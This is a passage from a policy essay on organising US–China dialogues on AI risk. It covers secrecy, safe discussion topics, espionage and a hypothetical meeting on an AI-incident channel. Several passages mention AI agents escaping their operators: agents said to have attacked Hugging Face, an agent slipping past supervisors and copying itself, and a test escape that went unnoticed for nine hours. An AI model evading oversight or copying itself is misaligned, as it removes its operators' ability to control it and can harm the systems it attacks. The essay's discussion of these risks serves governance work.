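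Secrecy hides what participants say from the public much better than from governments. According to Founders Pledge, participants usually expect people on the other side to brief their own officials, even when no official attends. The Chatham House Rule forbids participants to reveal who said what, but organisers cannot check whether a confidential report to a ministry names the speakers. A participant who fears her own government should assume that it will hear what she said.

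The rule still helps people who mainly worry about newspapers, employers or rivals for promotion. Guest and colleagues add that it can also protect ideas, because opponents cannot reject a proposal based on which country it came from. The evidence that the rule makes people more candid comes mainly from organisers, including those of Pugwash, who considered it essential. Ruhl's interviewees suggest that formal sessions are often stiff anyway. They say Chinese participants tend to read out prepared statements, then speak more freely during breaks, and several recommended evening drinks. If they are right, long dinners may encourage candour as much as any rule, and video calls cannot replace them.

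Organisers can name the participants who would benefit from publicity, leave out those it would harm, and state that the list is incomplete. The drawback is that journalists may try to find out who is missing.

A readout without names attracts less attention, but it can still describe the kinds of people who came. It can also list questions the experts are still unsure about, which would help funders decide what research to pay for. Participants may have fewer reasons to argue over a list of open questions than over a joint declaration.

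Admitting reporters, as Paul Berg did at Asilomar, makes most sense when a dialogue needs wide public acceptance. A compromise is to publish an analysis of anonymised transcripts, as the organisers of the Athens Roundtable did. That worked for a discussion of general rules, but an engineer describing a failure inside her company would probably prefer not to be recorded.

Anything an organiser keeps secret may become public. According to the guide, a good argument for safety dialogues will often be enough to answer critics. The argument is that everyone benefits if the people who build AI understand its dangers, and that rival countries have often discussed shared risks. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks talking to Chinese experts is disloyal. But critics of the Shaikh Group's meetings in Geneva were worried about espionage, and others could have asked who had paid, and an organiser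 needs facts to answer those questions. Before a reporter calls, an organiser should have a page ready that lists the funder, the agenda, the excluded topics and the governments that knew about the meetings.

### What is safe to discuss

Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote the IAPS brief to help organisers avoid leaks about how to build AI systems with offensive or military uses and about how capable a country's existing systems are. For example, a rival who learned of a weakness in a power grid's AI system would know where to attack.

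A topic is fairly safe if people can discuss it usefully without unpublished technical details or unpublished information about what anyone's systems can do. The brief applies this test to seven groups of topics.

| Topic | Why it is fairly safe | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices, such as outside audits | People can compare general lessons, and some of these practices also make theft harder | How a particular company audits its model, which could reveal the model's design or training data |
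| Domestic regulation | Much of it is public, such as whether a country has one AI regulator or several | Dangers that developers have found in unreleased models |
| International institutions and red lines | The subject is rules, so nobody has to explain how to build anything | Results of experiments on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI away from third countries | Knowing the norms for publishing research does not make them easier to evade | How companies protect their models from theft |
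| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Published research gives participants plenty to discuss | Problems seen only in secret systems |
| Some technical safety methods, such as spotting abnormal behaviour | They are unlikely to make a system more useful to a rival | Methods that improve safety and usefulness together, such as better training on human feedback |
| Tests of whether a model can evade human control | A rival could not easily turn this ability against another country | Tests of offensive abilities, such as help with biological weapons |

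The last row depends on how such tests work. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to bring out that ability with prompts or extra training. Explaining the test could therefore teach a rival how to obtain the ability. IAPS thought evasion was different because it is hard to see what a country would gain from an AI system that escapes its own operators. That view was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An agent that can slip past its supervisors and copy itself to another computer has many of the abilities a hacker needs. IAPS did foresee part of this problem, and warned that work on evasion tests could help people build more capable agents.

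Participants can also reveal information by what they emphasise. If the American participants keep returning to biological weapons, the Chinese participants may conclude that an American laboratory has seen something alarming. They may draw the same conclusion if they hear that a company has started testing for a new danger. An organiser can reduce this risk by fixing the agenda long before the meeting and basing it on published cases.

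A later paper by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggests different subjects for dialogue. They examined four areas of safety research and found two that may be particularly suitable: ways to verify what developers say about their systems, and shared protocols. They also warn that one side might hide a back door in software the two build together, a risk the IAPS brief left out. They cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. The researchers set out to compare risks rather than benefits, and several of them, including Conor McGurk of the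 Safe AI Forum, work on dialogues themselves.

A safe topic is of little use unless the two sides share some views on it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on how much companies should tell users about their systems. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later cancelled. Governments can also mean different things by the same words, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discovered when they began their glossaries.

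Leaks may be a smaller problem than officials fear. Guest and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it, and Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. This argument is weaker for company engineers, whose employers may not let them publish. Organisers could leave these engineers out if they don't need them, as the guide suggests, but then nobody in the room may know how the newest models behave.

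A dialogue can also do harm even if nothing leaks. Guest and his co-authors recall several occasions when people who heard about the dangers of powerful AI soon became more interested in having it, and in having it sooner. They want facilitators to keep bringing the discussion back to safety, though it is unclear whether a facilitator can do much about what an ambitious official concludes afterwards.

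### Spies, boasts and false claims

One of Ruhl's interviewees said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Ruhl, like the former American official who went to Thailand, is not very concerned about people who only listen, but he worries more about those who come to mislead. During the Cold War, the KGB and the East German Stasi funded parts of the Western peace movement and placed agents in it.

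Boasting may be a more common problem than espionage. A participant might hint that his country has a secret model two years ahead of anything public. If the other side believes him, its officials may ask for more money and fewer safety checks, and the dialogue will have made the AI race worse.

Founders Pledge recommends that organisers warn participants before a meeting that some of the people they will meet have more than one job and may report everything. During the meeting, it recommends that organisers ask for evidence when someone makes a striking claim. It also recommends holding a debriefing afterwards, or "hotwash", in which participants compare what they heard and decide what to believe. If organisers then brief officials, they should say in the memo which claims came without proof. In the case of the secret model, an analyst could check whether the country has bought enough chips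 to train it. IAPS also thinks debriefings could help participants notice that they are overestimating the other side's abilities.

These precautions take little effort, and intelligence services do something similar with their own sources. But warning participants about spies at the start of the day can discourage friendship, and if only the Americans stay behind for a debriefing, the Chinese will notice. Organisers could also compare notes with those of other dialogues to see whether the same doubtful claim is appearing elsewhere, but Ruhl found that they did this only occasionally.

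### Planning a meeting on AI incidents

Suppose a think tank in Singapore wants to help with the channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026. It plans a two-day meeting of ten Americans and ten Chinese to work out what should trigger a warning, which the governments left open. One of the Americans is an engineer at an AI company whose agent recently escaped from a test. The agenda uses published incidents and excludes chip exports, unreleased models and methods of attack.

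The organiser is considering two plans. Both use the Chatham House Rule, and in both she tells the two governments about the meeting because she could not hide it from them.

| Choice | Quiet plan | Open plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The two governments and the participants' employers | The same, plus congressional staff from both parties and the press |
| Who is named | Nobody | The 14 participants who agree, with a note that the list is incomplete |
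| What is published | Nothing; participants give officials a private memo | The funder and agenda beforehand, and two pages of proposals and open questions afterwards |

The quiet plan probably attracts better-informed people. The engineer's employer lets her attend because no competitor or senator will see her name, and a cautious Chinese professor accepts for similar reasons. A famous computer scientist declines because she can do more for the cause by signing something in public. The scientist does attend under the open plan. The engineer may still attend, since she can stay off the list, but her company's lawyers hesitate once they learn that reporters know about the meeting.

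Participants are also likely to be more candid under the quiet plan. On the first evening the engineer admits that her company took nine hours to notice that its agent had escaped. Everyone realises that a rule requiring a warning within six hours of an escape would be useless, and that the time limit should run from when the company finds out. Under the open plan she might tell the same story over dinner, but the group then spends the second afternoon arguing over the published text, because a Chinese participant will not accept the word "attack" for something no one intended. The organiser can save time by publishing the text under her own name and recording the disagreement, if the participants trust her to be fair.

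The open plan would attract criticism at once, the quiet plan only after somebody reveals the meeting. Under the open plan, a member of Congress might write to ask about a named Chinese scholar's ties to the Communist Party, and the scholar may withdraw. The organiser can reply the same day with details of the funder, the agenda and the excluded topics. Under the quiet plan, if a newspaper reports three months later that Americans secretly told Chinese experts about a security failure at an American company, the organiser cannot defend her choice of guests without naming them. If asked for comment, the White House may say only that it knew about the meeting.

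Either plan could succeed in getting ideas to officials. The private memo can include the nine-hour delay without naming the company, and an official can use the idea without admitting where it came from. But the memo is worthless if its reader changes jobs, and the Chinese copy may circulate more widely than the American one because Chinese participants are more likely to have to report to someone. The published text leaves out the engineer's story, but it can reach officials the organiser has never met, other AI companies, and countries not represented in the talks. Because it is dated, a researcher can later check whether the governments' rules resemble it.

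For this meeting, the open plan with a private memo is probably the better choice. Both governments have already said they want a channel, so the existence of the talks should embarrass nobody. But the engineer's story needs protection, and the Chatham House Rule and the incomplete list protect it reasonably well. If her company still refuses to send her, the organiser will have to decide whether the meeting is worth holding without the one person who has seen an agent escape.
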